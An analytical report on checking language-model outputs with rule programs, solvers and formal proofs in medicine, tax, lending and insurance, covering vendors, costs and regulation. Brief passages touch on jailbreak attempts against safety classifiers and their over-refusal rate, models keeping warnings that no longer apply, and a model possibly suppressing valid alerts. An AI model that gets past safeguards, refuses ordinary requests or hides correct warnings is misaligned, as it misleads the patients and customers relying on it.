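Programmers have been translating clinical guidelines into code since at least the 1990s, in languages such as Arden Syntax. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, describe the current standard, Clinical Quality Language, as expressive but slow to write, because experts must turn ambiguous prose into strict logic by hand. Language models can now draft much of the code. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates guidelines from NICE, which issues them for England, into answer set programming, a logic language that handles exceptions well. The model then extracts the facts about a patient, and the Clingo solver derives the recommendations. A doctor can trace each recommendation to a particular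 rule.

The dialysis exception to the dosing rule would look roughly like this:

reduce the dose if the impairment is severe and **not** on dialysis

An answer set program treats "not on dialysis" as true whenever it cannot prove that the patient is on dialysis. If the language model misses a line about dialysis in the notes, the program reduces the dose without warning. A safer design makes the model enter "yes", "no" or "not stated" and sends "not stated" cases to a person.

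### The same facts, with and without a rule program

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. In their system, MedDEx, a language model fills in fixed fields from the patient's record. A program then works out the cancer stage and follows the guideline's decision tree, and the model writes the treatment plan. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rules, which the researchers reviewed and froze before testing. The models that read the records were much smaller, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

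MedDEx, using the model Qwen3-8B, reached the reference conclusion in 96 percent of 7,458 cases from the MEGA-CDP benchmark. The same model alone did so in 83 percent, and the best of five more elaborate methods without a rule program did so in 84 percent. On a multiple-choice benchmark, MedDEx scored only about one point higher than the model alone, partly because the rules often left several options open.

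To isolate inference errors, the researchers gave every method the same extracted facts and the correct cancer stage for each lung cancer patient. Each method then chose which of nine guideline scenarios applied.

| Method of choosing the scenario | All cases | Metastatic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
| Model, with the guideline's entry rules added | 59.5% | 49.1% |
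| Model, with chain-of-thought reasoning added | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Model, with nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| Rule program | 79.9% | 86.8% |

Because the facts were identical, the 20-point gap between the rule program and the model's best result is due to inference. Telling the model to reason step by step did not close the gap. The rule program's disagreements with the reference answers are harder to interpret. Those answers came from software that searched doctors' plans for keywords, so a disagreement could mean a wrong fact, a mistake by that software, or a doctor who departed from the guideline.

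The researchers also tested the same rule program with worse inputs. When MedDEx worked out the stage itself from structured facts, it chose the same scenario as the doctors in 67 percent of cases. With a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage, agreement dropped to 25 percent, a loss due entirely to the inputs. Even the full system identified the exact stage in only 27 percent of the English cases with that model, far too low for clinical use.

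All of this is strong evidence about small models that a hospital might run on its own computers, but weak evidence about frontier models. There is some evidence that inference errors are more widespread. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of 28 language models on pairs of cases where a change in the patient's details determines whether a safety rule applies. One rule, for example, lowers the dose of the painkiller tramadol for older adults with severely reduced kidney function. The models were better at applying such rules than at dropping them when they no longer applied. They often kept a warning even after acknowledging that the condition for it was absent. A rule program working from the same facts would not make this error.

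*MedGuideX* (2026), a neural alternative, treats each recommendation as a decision tree and trains a model to follow the tree's path to the answer. This could reduce inference errors without a rule program at run time, but the hospital would have to retrain the model whenever the guideline changed.

### Sums and calculators

Better models have already removed much of the advantage that conventional software had in simple arithmetic. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, Goodell and colleagues found that purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers to clinical calculations from 64 to 4.8 percent for agents built on GPT models and from 88 to 16 percent for those built on LLaMA. But in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered every question about children's doses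 correctly without a solver, while Llama 3 8B got about a third wrong.

Choosing the right calculator is a different skill. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which calculator suited each clinical question. The best model, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly on 66 percent of 100 questions, while two human annotators averaged 79.5 percent. About half of the best models' errors came from misunderstanding the question or the case, which a calculator cannot correct.

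Machine-written calculators can be wrong too. *AgentMD* used a language model to build more than 2,000 risk calculators from medical abstracts. In a sample of 100, the calculators passed 91.6 percent of the unit tests, so a hospital would have to check each one before relying on it.

### When two guidelines disagree

Medical societies write most guidelines for one disease at a time, but many patients have several. Xie and Du looked for contradictions in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs for diabetes that also protect the heart and kidneys. For example, one rule might recommend the drug for chronic kidney disease while another advises against it for patients with low blood pressure. The SMT solver Z3 checks whether the same patient can meet both conditions. In this case a patient can, so the rules conflict for anyone who has both problems.

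After an expert corrected the translated rules, the solver found 2,442 pairs of rules that conflict only where their conditions overlap, 115 in which a specific rule contradicts a more general one, and 37 in which two rules give opposite advice for exactly the same patients. The solver can list every such pair, but it cannot determine whether protecting the kidneys matters more than avoiding a fall in blood pressure. It also counts a conflict if the two conditions are logically compatible, even if hardly any real patient meets both.

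Without the expert's corrections, the system still scored 0.861 out of 1 for finding conflicts, on a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-5 scored 0.298 when it read the rules directly. This comparison probably overstates the solver's advantage. The researchers built the test from their own system's output and then had experts correct it, so the test was less likely to include conflicts the system had overlooked. GPT-5 also had no solver to call.

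The translation remained a weak point. The expert found about 80 percent of 565 rules exactly right. In more than half of the mistakes, the rule left out context that the guideline gave elsewhere. For instance, a rule from a section on treating type 2 diabetes could omit the condition that the patient has diabetes, and so apply to everyone.

### Why doctors override alerts

Hospitals have used rule-based prescribing alerts for decades, but Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that numerous studies have found that prescribers often override them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at American primary care practices between 2009 and 2011. Doctors and other prescribers accepted only 40 percent, although the practices had already tried to screen out unimportant warnings. Reviewers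 examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and considered 68 percent appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

In two Saudi hospitals, clinical decision support software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Staff overrode 95 percent of all alerts and gave no reason for 38 percent. Of the alerts reviewers assessed, those about drug allergies were most likely to be wrongly overridden.

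A checker that never misses a violation can still prevent little harm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 orders are dangerous, and the checker flags all 10 along with 990 harmless ones. If busy doctors override 95 percent of the alerts without distinguishing the dangerous orders from the harmless ones, 9 or 10 of the dangerous orders will usually go through.

Language models could help by reading free-text notes for facts that the rules need. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compares a conventional rule system with one that adds a language model. For groups such as frail older patients and people with kidney disease, the rule system found none of the real risks, because the relevant facts were in the notes instead of database fields. The combined system found most of them, and a larger share of its alerts were correct. However, it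 wrongly flagged salt solution, which nurses use to dilute drugs and flush lines, because the package leaflet doesn't list those uses.

If a model's reading of the notes cut the false alarms in the example from 990 to 40, one alert in five would be right, and doctors would have a better reason to read the alerts. But the model might suppress a correct alert by inventing an exception, and then no doctor would see the warning. For the most dangerous combinations, it would be safer to let the model explain alerts but never remove them.

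Models working alone also produce false alarms. *MDIA* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which a model detected every patient with a medication problem but fully resolved only 46.9 percent of cases, mostly because it applied guidelines without enough context. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) gives examples of such failures. The system treated two strengths of the blood pressure drug ramipril as a duplicate, although the patient needed both to reach 3.75 mg. A simple rule against duplicate drugs would have raised the same false alarm. The system also recommended replacing two perindopril tablets with a single 6 mg tablet that doesn't exist. In another case, the family doctor's records omitted a diabetic patient's insulin because a hospital supplied it, and logical checking can't recover information missing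 from the record.

### Tax law as a program

Tax and benefit rules suit programs better than most medical guidelines because legislators define the terms and the result is often a number. For 2025, for example, most Americans who itemize their deductions can deduct state and local taxes only up to a cap that depends on income:

cap = max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.3 × max(0, income − 500,000))

A household with an income of $550,000 has a cap of $25,000, and the cap stays at $10,000 for incomes of $600,000 or more. Married people who file separately have half of each dollar limit.

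Laws often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. The programming language Catala, which Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in *Catala* (2021), copies this structure with default logic, in which a general rule applies unless an exception replaces it. French family benefits normally require two dependent children, but one is enough in the overseas departments. A Catala programmer can write the second rule as an exception without changing the first. If two exceptions of equal rank apply to the same family, the program reports a conflict instead of silently choosing one. The developers also proved that their translation of Catala into a simpler programming language preserves its meaning, but lawyers still have to check the Catala code against the statute.

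### Pricing the errors

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 100 invented tax cases under nine sections of the American tax code, edited to remove ambiguity. Models either calculated the tax directly or translated the law and the facts into Prolog, whose engine then did the calculation. In another version, experts had already translated the law, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar cases as examples. If a program failed to run, the system declined to answer.

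The researchers then estimated what the errors would cost a company that accepted liability for them. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the whole overpayment. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10 percent of the true amount, whichever is larger, the cost is a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing, which makes the measure lenient towards systems that tend to understate the tax. If the system declines to answer, the cost is $270, the average cost of filing an American tax return.

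| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, translates law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 |
| DeepSeek-R1, translates law and facts | 38 | 10 | 52 | $250 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two direct answers must agree | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, translates law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
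| GPT-5, experts translated the law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

The solver helped o3 a great deal, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 got fewer answers right when they had to translate the law themselves. For DeepSeek-R1, asking twice and declining when the answers differed cost less than using the solver. The cost estimates are also uncertain. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5's direct answers runs from about $11 to $587, so the study doesn't establish that the solver saved money for GPT-5 without the experts' translation.

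The expert translation made the biggest difference. Of the $15.78 average cost in the last row, $13.50 comes from the five refusals, so the nine wrong answers cost only about $25 each. Since experts had translated the law into Prolog and Prolog did the inference, the errors must have come from GPT-5's translation of the facts or the question. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), which introduced the test cases, had warned that small translation mistakes can make a Prolog solver fail completely.

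The benefit varies between tasks as well as models. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on difficult questions about taxes, airline baggage fees, housing and immigration. For baggage fees, all eight did better with Prolog than without it when given worked examples, and OpenAI's o3 rose from 38 to 91 percent. Without examples, seven of the eight did worse using Prolog than answering directly, so a solver is of little use when the model can't write suitable code for it.

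### Tax returns with 2026 models

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had newer models translate whole tax forms and their official instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, used here as an ordinary programming language. Each computed box on a form becomes a small function. The system runs the code on sample returns, compares every box with the expected value and has the model rewrite any function that gives a wrong result. Accountants wrote the separate returns used in the final test.

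| Model, tax year 2025 | Direct answers, with web search | Code, one attempt | Code, ordinary debugging | Code, repaired box by box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

These figures are the shares of returns that were completely correct. Even the newest models made many mistakes when they filled in a return directly, and all three did much better after writing and debugging a program. This is the best recent evidence that rule programs still improve the accuracy of frontier models. But the models wrote the programs themselves, so the result also supports the view that a strong general model needs little more than a way to run and test code. Ordinary debugging did at least as well as the special repair method.

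A mistake in a program affects every tax return that uses the faulty line. For tax year 2024, GPT-5.5 got the line for refunds wrong, and only 35 percent of its returns were correct after repair. The advantage of a program is that fixing such a line once corrects it for everybody.

A program that gets every test return right may still contain errors. The percentages for the 2025 programs are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 test returns, and a program that gets all 40 right could still have a true error rate of up to 7 percent. The test returns also ran only about 73 percent of the code's branches. Han and colleagues therefore sampled 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and had Claude Code try to prove that each was equivalent to a reference version. It succeeded for 43 and found inputs that gave different results for the other 7. Six of these differences came from errors by Opus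 5.5, although its repaired programs had filled in about 98 percent of the boxes correctly in the tests. The seventh came from an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 allowance instead of $200,000. Testing on a few dozen realistic returns would probably have missed these errors.

### A reason that a lender can reproduce

A lender may have to explain a refusal months later to the applicant, an auditor or a court. Suppose its rule limits debt payments to 40 percent of income, and an applicant who earns $4,000 a month has payments of $1,720, or 43 percent. A program given the same version of the rule will produce the same refusal for this applicant, or any other with the same figures, each time it runs. It can also show which comparison failed and calculate that payments of $1,600 would have passed.

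A language model could write the same explanation, but the real cause of the refusal might be something else in the application, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Jurayj and colleagues make this point about tax. A logic program guarantees that the system reached its result by the steps the program sets out, whereas a model's written reasoning is less closely tied to its answer and can mislead the reader.

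This guarantee covers only the steps after extraction. Suppose an insurance policy covers sudden leaks but not gradual seepage, and a model reads an adjuster's note and classifies the damage as "gradual". The program can reproduce the refusal perfectly, but the customer is likely to dispute the word "gradual". The insurer should therefore keep the sentence the model relied on, the extracted facts and the version of the rules. Many lenders also use statistical credit scores, and being able to reproduce a score exactly doesn't make it a good reason for refusing a loan.

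### Logic for inputs, similarity for outputs

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system built for an expert who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. Before a small language model drafts a section of a report, the system uses logic to check that it has enough information. The system might require either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. The method, called a tableau, opens a branch for each alternative and blocks the draft only if every branch fails.

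After the model writes the section, the system compares it with the source material. It uses text patterns to extract dates, numbers and identifiers for exact comparison. For whole statements, it combines several similarity measures, including one that compares vectors representing the meaning of each sentence.

| Check | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, by logic | — | 100% |
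| Dates, numbers and identifiers, by text patterns | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases, by rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements, by similarity | 72% | 65% |

Only the input check carries a formal guarantee. It prevents the model from writing until the required fields meet the stated conditions, but a wrong serial number that meets them can still pass. The output checks have only detection rates, measured in 100 test runs each. Even the exact comparison of identifiers missed 17 percent of the invented ones, since it can compare only those that the text patterns pick out. The similarity check is weaker still because "the battery failed" and "the battery did not fail" use nearly the same words. If the system had an independent 72 percent chance of detecting each of three invented statements in a draft, it would catch all three only 37 percent of the time.

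The expert needed about 30 percent less time per report with the system, but this figure comes from only three reports written with it and three without. Writing took half as long, while the final review took twice as long. The extra review is important because the output checks alone would let many errors through.

### Sorting the tasks

When the rules are closed and the data are clean, a conventional program should make the decision. Examples include tax forms with completed boxes and a dosing rule that uses a laboratory value and a drug chosen from a list. The language model is more useful beforehand, for drafting the code and searching for errors in it. Experts should check the rules and, where they can, have a solver compare two independently written versions, as the example of the widowed taxpayers' allowance shows.

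Some tasks have closed rules but messy data, such as applying cancer guidelines to doctors' notes or assessing insurance claims described in letters. A model has to extract the facts, and most of the remaining risk is in that step. The rule program can still reduce this risk by identifying which facts affect the result. If a model extracts twelve facts about a patient, the program can change each in turn and check whether the recommendation changes. A pharmacist might then need to confirm only the kidney value and the dialysis status. This works less well if several facts are wrong at once or if the model has missed a fact.

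No written rule settles whether a frail patient should have a major operation or whether a new business deserves a loan, and forcing such questions into logic can make the answers worse. Dou and colleagues tested eight models on immigration appeals, which require weighing several legal factors, and six scored higher when they answered directly than when they wrote a Prolog program. This is weak evidence because there were only 28 appeals and most scores were not far from guessing, so it also gives no reason to trust the direct answers. A program can still enforce fixed requirements around such a decision, such as a maximum dose or a required document. For the judgment itself, a hospital or bank has to compare the model with experienced people on real cases and leave the final decision to someone accountable for it.

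## What companies deploy, and why

Rule programs suit tax forms and dosing limits, but most companies that put a language model in front of customers check it with another neural network. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a language model trained to classify user messages and chatbot replies as safe or unsafe under a list of hazards. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation classifier, and the large cloud companies sell similar filters. To catch factual errors, companies often add a second language model to judge whether the source documents support the answer.

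These checks are popular partly because nobody has to write a formula. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic listed permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary English, had a language model generate examples from the list, and trained classifiers on them. The classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to extract dangerous information from 86 to 4.4 percent. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and required about 24 percent more computation. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed at a rate of 4.4 percent, but a company that mainly fears embarrassing replies can accept that rate.

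Companies mostly deploy symbolic tools by letting the model call them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let developers give a model a sandbox for running code, and that code can use a free solver such as Z3. The customer doesn't write a specification and may never know that a solver was used. This setup provides no formal guarantee, because the model can also skip the tool.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

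Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has sold ARc since August 2025 under the name Automated Reasoning checks. The AWS launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), uses a mortgage lender as its example. After the software translates the lender's approval policy, an employee marks generated scenarios as possible or impossible. The employee also writes test questions with expected verdicts, and the lender can rerun these tests whenever the policy changes.

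AWS promised "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". By June 2026, it was instead claiming up to 99 percent accuracy "in detecting correct responses" (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026). That wording is misleading because, at its strictest setting, ARc approved only 15 percent of the correct answers in its developers' test.

The technical documentation, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, is worded much more carefully. A Valid verdict covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables capture. If no variable records whether a doctor's note is fake, the checks might pass a student's claim that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake one. The checks work only in American English and need the complete answer, so a chatbot cannot display the answer as it generates it. They don't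 detect attempts to manipulate the chatbot. They may time out on exponents, which a bank needs for compound interest. They only report a verdict, so the customer's own software has to block any answer that fails.

AWS charges for every request, including those that end in "ambiguous". Content filters have cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units since the price cut announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). A unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so filtering a million short answers costs $150. AWS's European price list, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, includes each ordinary filter but not Automated Reasoning checks. Even at ten times the price of a filter, a million Automated Reasoning checks would cost $1,500, far less than an expert's time to write and test the policy.

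The delay grows with the number of variables. traeai's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, a repost of an Amazon article, describes an education company that turned a school-safety framework into ten logical rules. According to the article, response time fell from between 8 and 13 seconds to 1.5 seconds, and setting up rules took up to 80 percent less work. The consulting firm PwC built the system and was also Amazon's launch partner, so these figures do not come from an independent source. Ten rules are far fewer than the 1,467 that ARc extracted from a single long document.

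### Start-ups that sell proofs

Amazon checks answers against a policy, whereas most of the new verification companies check software. The best-funded ones began with mathematics. Soni, in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, reports that Harmonic's Aristotle can now verify C programs and Verilog chip designs, and that customers pay by usage. Axiom scored perfectly in the Putnam competition before turning to code, according to *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (The Indian Express, 2026). *Harmonic building verification cloud platform*, from the investor-research site Sacra, says that Axiom charges for licences and usage credits.

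| Company | Reported funding | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $295 million | Proofs in mathematics, software and chip design |
| Axiom | $264 million | Proofs in mathematics and software |
| &Truth (AndTruth) | $70 million | Planned tools for specifying and proving software |
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million | Answers with proofs in tax, medicine and finance |
| Lanyon AI | $10.6 million | Simulations and code for engineering, with proofs |
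| Theorem | $6 million | Verification for AI laboratories and chip designers |

Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, also works on code verification. In January 2026 it appointed Yann LeCun, a co-author of *Deep Learning for AI*, to chair its research board.

Companies advertise more than their proofs can guarantee. Harmonic says its technology "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations", but Lean can guarantee only that a conclusion follows from a formal statement. A SiliconANGLE (2026) article about Axiom quotes the sales argument that hallucination is "architectural" and the next generation of models won't fix it. That is a prediction, and many error rates have fallen as models have improved, which is evidence against it.

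Pramaana Labs (2026) comes closest to what a hospital or bank would want. Its system encodes the American tax code, clinical protocols and financial rules, and answers only when it has a proof. The company says it has never produced "a confidently wrong verified answer", but that means little unless we know what share of questions the system refuses. Lanyon AI (2026) criticizes rivals whose language models write code and proof separately, because the two may not match. Its software removes that risk by deriving both from one specification, but a language model still writes the specification.

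&Truth, which emerged in October 2026, makes the boldest numerical claims. Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the company claims AI speeds up verification at least a hundredfold and its own automation speeds it up another hundredfold. It published no benchmark results for either figure. TrustList reports in *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* that the company has no public product or customer yet. &Truth plans a "specification factory" to turn business requirements into formal ones. If this works, it would address the hardest part of the work.

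The gains from AI varied widely in two projects by people now at &Truth. Ilya Sergey, a co-founder, used Claude to help verify a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days. Lean (2026) gives an estimate of five to six months without AI, which implies a four- or fivefold speed-up. The business outlet Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Chuyue Sun and colleagues verified the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for under $500, and that a similar project had taken three specialists five months. The earlier project took several hundred times as much labour, though it may have made the later one easier.

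Start-ups also compete with the laboratories whose models they use or imitate. Metz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing software verification.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused.

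In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada negligent. The airline had argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it gives companies little reason to hope they can escape liability by blaming the software.

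A logical check could have caught this mistake, because "no claims after travel" is a simple rule and the answer contradicted it. A neural judge reading the same page would probably have caught it too. The airline could also have shown the official text for any question about refunds, which requires no AI. The case is therefore a good argument for checking answers, but not for any particular method.

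### What a buyer has to weigh

Suppose a share q of a chatbot's answers are wrong. A checker stops a share s of the wrong answers and refuses a share r of the right ones. A wrong answer that reaches a customer costs the company L on average, and an employee's reply to a refused question costs h. Ignoring the small price of each check, the checker saves this much per answer:

q × s × (L − h) − (1 − q) × r × h

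Suppose an airline's chatbot gets 2 percent of answers wrong, and a checker blocks 95 percent of those. An employee replies in place of each blocked answer, at a cost of $5. If one wrong answer in twenty leads to a payout like Air Canada's and the rest cost nothing, the average loss per wrong answer, L, is about $41. The checker then saves 64 cents per answer if it also blocks 1 percent of right answers, but loses $1.77 per answer if it blocks half of them. The airline breaks even when the checker blocks about 14 percent of right answers.

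The costs are different in a hospital. If 1 order in 1,000 is wrong, an error costs $100,000 and a pharmacist's review costs $5, a checker that refuses half of the correct orders still saves about $92 per order. This assumes that pharmacists review the refused orders properly instead of overriding the checker, as busy prescribers often do. If they do review them properly, a strict symbolic check can be worth paying for with dangerous drugs, even though it can be a waste of money for baggage questions.

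The saving also has to cover the cost of writing and maintaining the specification. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes how existing rule systems for public agencies depend on exhaustive manual rule-writing and expert maintenance. A few weeks of that work is a small expense for a chatbot that gives a million answers a year, but a large one for a clinic that asks a few hundred questions. The expense is higher if policies change every month.

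Plain prompting has maintenance problems too. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) point out in *PolicyGuard* that when a company puts its whole policy into a prompt, the logic the model applies stays implicit, so staff find it hard to inspect or test. In their system for reviewing confidentiality agreements, a model answers small questions about individual clauses, and a program then applies the company's rules to the answers. The company can therefore edit and test each negotiating rule separately. This is useful when lawyers revise a policy often, provided that someone on staff can read the rules.

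Few people can write or judge a formal specification. Amazon reduces the problem by asking users about concrete scenarios instead of formulas, and &Truth wants to automate more of the work. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that automated specifications can give developers a false sense of security. According to the same article, Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to update it cautiously because reviews take so long. Will Wilson says his company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and its own tests later found more faults in the code, though he has an interest in saying so because Antithesis sells testing.

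Response time matters mainly in conversation. A customer used to a reply within a second will notice the wait for a complete, checked answer, but a loan applicant won't mind ten more seconds. In an interview with Nihill (*AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*), Byron Cook of Amazon suggested finance and travel as good uses because a customer could get an independently checkable record of why a decision was right. He thought the method was less useful for ambiguous questions.

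Nihill also cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 51 percent of respondents said their organizations had seen at least one bad result from AI, and about a third reported consequences from inaccuracy. Many companies keep using these systems, which suggests that most of the errors cost them little. But L includes only what the company pays. If a patient or a rejected borrower bears most of the harm, a company can rationally choose the cheapest check and still leave society worse off.

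### Did scaling starve the alternatives?

Marcus thinks companies rarely deploy neurosymbolic systems partly because hardly anyone paid to develop them. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he complained that leading neural-network researchers had been hostile to symbols for years, and recalled Geoffrey Hinton telling European leaders that further investment in symbol manipulation would be "a huge mistake". Sara Hooker gave another explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available computers and not because it is better. Graphics processors, developed for video games, happened to be very good at the arithmetic of neural networks but are much less suited to the branching searches of a logic solver.

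The six companies in the table have raised about $670 million between them, while Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025. One would expect this gap under either explanation, since investors also put money into whatever already works.

Defenders of scaling reply that symbolic AI has already had substantial investment. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent about $400 million on logic-based computing from 1982, and the American Cyc project spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand. Neural networks received less funding then. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a network trained on two consumer graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Large investments in neural networks came afterwards, so in image recognition they were clearly made on merit.

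The historical argument against symbolic methods is weaker for hybrids, because the projects of the 1980s had no strong neural component and ImageNet did not test reasoning under explicit rules. Hybrids also did not lose every comparison with general models. General models overtook AlphaProof at the Mathematical Olympiad, but Harmonic's Lean-based system solved as many problems as they did that year. On tax returns, the newest models did much better when they wrote and debugged a program than when they answered directly.

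Two kinds of evidence could separate the explanations. Historians could check, task by task, whether funding for hybrids fell before or after they lost a fair comparison. Researchers could also give hybrid and neural teams equal budgets for the same task at several sizes, say $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. If the neural system's error rate fell from 8 to 4 to 2 percent while the hybrid's fell from 6 to 2 to 0.7 percent, that would suggest underinvestment had held hybrids back. If the hybrid's rate stayed at about 5 percent, that would support Sutton's view that built-in knowledge helps at first and then levels off. The budgets would have to include the cost of any pretrained model, because otherwise the hybrid team could benefit from scaling without counting what it cost.

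Nobody has run such a comparison, and the new start-ups are a poor substitute for one because the general models they rely on keep improving. Marcus's claim is plausible but unproved for reliability under explicit rules. The harm may also be smaller than he fears, because investment in scaling produced the models that now write formal proofs.

People on both sides have money at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn more when customers use larger models and longer reasoning, while a rule program costs almost nothing to run and brings them no token revenue. Verification companies profit from the belief that models will never be reliable alone. Marcus, well known for his criticism of scaling, has founded two AI companies. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote both *Reluplex* and the study of Texas traffic rules, now co-leads &Truth. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, is a vice-president at AWS and chief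 architect of the organization that develops Lean (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*).

Many investors back both formal methods and scaling, so they evidently don't regard the two as mutually exclusive. Amazon sells logic checks and has put billions of dollars into Anthropic. Menlo Ventures has invested in Axiom and Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures in Pramaana Labs and OpenAI. Nvidia's venture arm owns part of Harmonic, and Nvidia sells the chips that scaling depends on.

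### What regulators require in medicine and finance

The main European and American rules for AI in medicine and finance call for testing, documentation and human oversight. They don't call for formal proof, though a proof can serve as supporting evidence.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and technical documents, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. They must also test the systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and declare their accuracy. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A language model with a measured error rate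 can satisfy the accuracy requirement if the rate is appropriate to its purpose.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. The manufacturer submits test results and a description of the product's risks, and often has to show only that the product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The manufacturer can also get advance approval for a plan to change an AI model later, which includes the tests each change must pass. For infusion pumps, the FDA's 2014 guidance recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that the pump is safe. A proof about the dosing software would fit well into such an argument, but good tests are also acceptable.

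Some software for doctors is exempt from FDA review if it meets certain conditions, including that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the agency loosened its guidance to let exempt software offer a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. A program that displays the rule and the patient's kidney value meets the independent-review condition more easily than a model whose written reasons may not match its calculation. The exemption therefore gives developers some incentive to use traceable rules, but no incentive to prove anything about them.

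American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks test models, validate their underlying theory, compare predictions with outcomes and monitor products from outside suppliers. It excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", along with rule-based software that involves no statistical or economic theory. If a bank uses a language model to read an applicant's letters, a statistical model to score the applicant and a rule program to enforce a debt limit, the guidance covers only the scoring model.

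The guidance is also not enforceable, and FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell cautions that banks' general risk management duties still apply to generative AI. The regulators planned to ask for comments on how banks use generative AI, but according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), they had not yet done so in July.

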